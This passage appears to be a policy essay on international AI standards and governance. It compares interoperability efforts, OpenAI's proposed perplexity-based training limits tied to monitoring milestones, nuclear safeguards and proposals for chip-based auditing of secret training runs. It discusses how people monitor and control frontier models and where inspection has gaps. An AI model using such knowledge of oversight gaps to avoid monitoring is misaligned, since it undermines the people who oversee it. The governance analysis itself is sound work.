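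The ITU has the better claim to identifiers for agents. ITU's *AI for Good 2026* puts automated traffic at more than half of all internet traffic, and agents need websites and telephone companies in many countries to recognise them. Someone could therefore argue that models and agents should share one system under the ITU, especially as governments may distrust identifiers from a foundation funded by companies' fees.

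A hospital that wants to know which model it is running can use existing formats now, and should not have to wait for 25 projects on agents to finish and a dispute over privacy to be settled. If the companies wrote a lax rule on when an altered model needs a new identifier, other countries could vote it down in ISO and IEC before it became an international standard.

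## What specifications cannot settle and treaties might

Plans to give AI specifications to ISO, the ITU or the Network assume that the older standards bodies are a fair guide to what is possible. But the postal union and the Metre Convention are well known partly because they lasted, and people write fewer histories of attempts that failed. In 1986, for example, the IEC published a design for a universal household plug. It would have benefited travellers and manufacturers, and no government's security was at stake. South Africa and Brazil adopted plugs based on it, but most countries kept their own because their buildings already had millions of incompatible sockets.

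### A sample of survivors

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) compared four efforts to make technical systems or rules work together: telecommunications, the internet, the measurement of nanomaterials, and the sharing of environmental maps in the European Union. They chose cases from different periods and fields, with different outcomes. For each, they examined why people wanted interoperability, the political and commercial climate, what people did and how it turned out.

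The nanomaterials project was a clear success. In 2011 the European Commission recommended defining a nanomaterial as a material in which at least half of the particles measure 1 to 100 nanometres in at least one dimension (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Nobody had a validated method for counting such particles. If one laboratory found 48% of a powder's particles in that range and another found 55%, only the second would classify the powder as a nanomaterial.

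The NanoDefine project, with 29 partners from 11 countries, then assessed more than 40 measuring techniques and wrote 23 standard procedures. It also built a software tool that helps laboratories choose a technique and classify a material. Hundreds of organisations have used the tool, and the Commission's revised definition of 2022 refers to the project.

The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 had mixed results. It required members to publish environmental map data, such as river networks and land use, in common formats. Only Belgium wrote the directive into national law by the 2009 deadline, and the other 26 members faced legal proceedings. By 2023 more than 95% of the required datasets were online, and Denmark had cut its environmental reporting costs by 40%. But 35% of the datasets on rivers and lakes were out of date. The specifications were also written for data that rarely changed, so the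 Netherlands had to build costly extra software to use them with live air-quality readings.

Faveri and colleagues draw four lessons for AI: write rules that can change with the technology, agree early on definitions and measurements, verify compliance instead of relying on goodwill, and bring engineers and regulators together. They acknowledge that their cases are mostly European and North American, and that other researchers might explain the same events differently.

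The sample also leaves out failed attempts, since all four cases produced something that people still use. It can show how an agreement works, but not how often attempts succeed or which practices cause success. Suppose 80 groups try to write a standard in open meetings, 20 try in closed ones, and a tenth of each kind succeed. A researcher who studies only the ten successes will find that eight held open meetings and may conclude that openness helps, although it made no difference.

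Comparing successes with failures in the same field is more informative. The contest between TCP/IP and Open Systems Interconnection allows such a comparison, as do the Berlin and Dubai conferences. INSPIRE offers a similar one, because 27 governments had to apply the same text. Sweden converted all its data, while Greece, which had outdated land registers, kept one system for the EU and another for itself. Old systems were an obstacle there, as they were for the universal plug. That obstacle should be smaller for a common AI incident report format, because AI incident databases are still young.

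### Dull parts of a famous subject

The older bodies also benefited from working on questions that few voters have an opinion on, such as how to calculate the check digit of a parcel number. Many voters now have an opinion on AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. AI was also an issue in the American midterm elections that November.

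Narrow parts of the subject may still attract little political interest. The law firm WilmerHale's review of the midterms found candidates campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which have little to do with the fields in an incident report. Faveri and colleagues describe how public concern about the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials also pushed regulators towards caution while chemists were working on the measuring procedures. In early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT made AI famous, the ITU approved its AI benchmark standard in 51 days.

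But people ignore technical details only while little depends on them. Few people outside the postal world followed terminal dues until online shopping made them expensive. In AI, even the vocabulary has become political, as the White House's "SI" and the Network's change of name show. If a test score decides whether a company can release a model worth billions of dollars, the company's lawyers and rival governments will study the scoring rules.

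Rules for recording facts, such as a date field or a file's hash, therefore have a good chance of staying obscure, while thresholds have almost no chance. But people can turn a measurement into a threshold without changing how it is calculated, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026 for a number that AI researchers had used for years.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

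In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's scores on 22 November and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki conceded that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. Current methods of checking a model's alignment will probably work less well by then. Developers would therefore commit not to cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

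On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

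Part of this is an ordinary specification problem. Davidmanheim objected that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model's developer. If the passage has 5,500 characters, the loss per character is 0.18 for both. A standards body could set the unit, choose the test passages and decide how to keep them out of training data.

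Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

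A better measure would still leave the main decisions open. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored the limit. The post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that people around the world should decide the bounds of AI democratically, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

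### Decisions that no specification contains

A police officer with an accurate weighbridge can establish that a lorry weighs 45 tonnes, but a legislature has to decide whether lorries that heavy may use the road. AI specifications leave similar decisions to governments.

| Decision | What a specification can supply | What governments still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Comparable estimates of danger, with their uncertainty | How to weigh the danger against the benefits |
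| When to stop training | A measure of capability and a test of monitoring | Where the limit is and who can order a halt |
| Who may own dangerous models | Identifiers and security requirements | Whether companies, some states, all states or nobody may have them |
| How to catch a state that cheats | Methods for inspecting chips and data centres | Inspectors' right to enter, and the penalties |

Governments can disagree about acceptable risk even if they agree on every measurement. Suppose they all accept that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1% to 1.2%, which adds 20 expected deaths a year. The model would also save 50 patients a year in the country that built it. That country's government might reasonably release the model, while a neighbour that faces the same risk but gets none of the medical benefits might reasonably object, and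 more precise tests would not resolve the dispute.

### How nuclear safeguards join measurement to obligation

Nuclear safeguards combine agreed measurement procedures with a political limit. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Through a political bargain rather than a technical finding, the treaty treats the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 differently and does not require them to accept the same inspections.

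Each state without nuclear weapons keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them with their own measurements, seals and cameras. At a plutonium plant, the basic calculation is:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 120 kilograms, receives 300, ships 290 and ends with 125. Five kilograms are missing on paper, but all four figures have measurement errors, so the total would rarely be zero even at an honest plant. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. If inspectors set their alarm so that an honest plant triggers it 5% of the time, the chance of detecting an 8-kilogram diversion depends on the standard uncertainty of the calculation:

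| Standard uncertainty | Alarm level | Chance of detecting an 8 kg diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.6 kg | Almost 100% |
| 3 kg | 4.9 kg | 85% |
| 8 kg | 13.2 kg | 26% |

With an uncertainty of 3 kilograms, the missing 5 kilograms would barely trigger the alarm. Better instruments can reduce the uncertainty, but someone also has to make the partly political decisions about how large a diversion matters, how many false alarms honest states should tolerate and what should happen after an alarm.

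In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples from North Korea indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported the case to the UN Security Council. The inspectors had found the discrepancy, but other states could not agree on a response that would stop the programme permanently. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

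In Iraq the problem was detection. Inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, but outsiders uncovered its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for additional agreements that give inspectors more information and access to more places. These agreements bind only the states that accept them.

### An agency and a chip agreement for AI

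*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes similar institutions for frontier AI. An International AI Agency would promote research, share the benefits of AI, develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, states could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their domestic regulation. Access to chips would give reluctant states a reason to join, much as access to other states' incident reports could persuade a state to file its own.

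Belfield thinks the nuclear comparison is useful because frontier AI needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Governments could therefore focus on a few firms. They could require risk assessments before large training runs and eventually block runs that seemed too dangerous.

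Auditors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditors learn nothing about what it is calculating. If a secret run occupies a fifth of the chips in a data centre and the auditors challenge 20, the chance that they miss every busy chip is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. This method won't find a run in an undeclared data centre, just as checks on Iraq's declared nuclear material did not reveal its secret programme.

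The plan also depends on more capable models needing more computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken the case for it. Belfield also started partly from a US executive order that set a computing threshold for extra scrutiny, but the Trump administration revoked that order in January 2025.

Belfield's plan also deals with ownership. The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project, which Belfield argues could be more legitimate and secure than projects run by large technology companies or single states. China would probably disagree, although the plan leaves room for later agreements with adversaries.

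On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. But Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades. The nuclear ones took 17 years, from President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for an agency until the NPT came into force.

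### Groundwork, substitute or excuse

People who see specifications as groundwork for a treaty can argue that states need to measure something before they can limit it. European regulators struggled to apply their definition of nanomaterials until laboratories had reliable ways to count the particles. The IAEA adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, seven years before states began signing the NPT. Belfield's plan would also start with technical steps, including joint evaluations of frontier models and a registry of chips with unique identifiers. In November 2025 OpenAI suggested that safety research could inform global decisions, such as whether the field should slow down.

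The history of the nuclear test ban partly supports this view. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed in under two months on a network of about 180 stations to detect nuclear explosions. Diplomats still failed to ban underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

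A new group of experts began work in 1976 on a common system for exchanging earthquake data, which can also reveal underground explosions. When states negotiated a complete ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s, they could build on that system. The treaty they adopted in 1996 has still not come into force, but its monitoring stations operate and have detected North Korea's tests.

Second, specifications could make a treaty unnecessary. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves within two weeks of each other without any government requiring it. Binding law doesn't guarantee compliance, as INSPIRE's missed deadlines show. NanoDefine's procedures spread because they solved a problem laboratories already had.

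This argument works for formats and measures but not for limits. A developer that keeps training while its rivals stop gains an advantage, so a limit on training is a collaboration problem. OpenAI says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". It has also written that it wants Congress to impose safety requirements on the few laboratories at the frontier, so even the main corporate supporter of common limits does not want to rely on self-regulation alone.

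Critics could reply that technical work mainly gives governments an excuse to put off harder decisions. States carried out hundreds of nuclear tests in the 20 years between the start of the seismic experts' work and the 1996 treaty. The postponement of some of the AI Act's rules is a more recent example. Similarly, a government that wanted to miss Guterres's deadline could insist on waiting for an ISO standard that would take longer than a year.

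But it is hard to show that governments would have acted sooner without the technical work. The nuclear powers kept testing mainly because they wanted to develop and check their warheads, not because the seismologists' work was unfinished. The European case is better evidence of harm, since late standards were among the official reasons for the delay.

The groundwork view has the most support, as long as it doesn't imply that groundwork alone will produce a treaty. Agreed measurements can shorten negotiations once governments want a limit, but they did not make governments want one in 1958. Negotiators can reduce the risk of delay by working on the limit and the measurement together. They could adopt a rough measure of AI capability first and let experts improve it later, much as the IAEA strengthened its inspections in 1997 without an amendment to the NPT.
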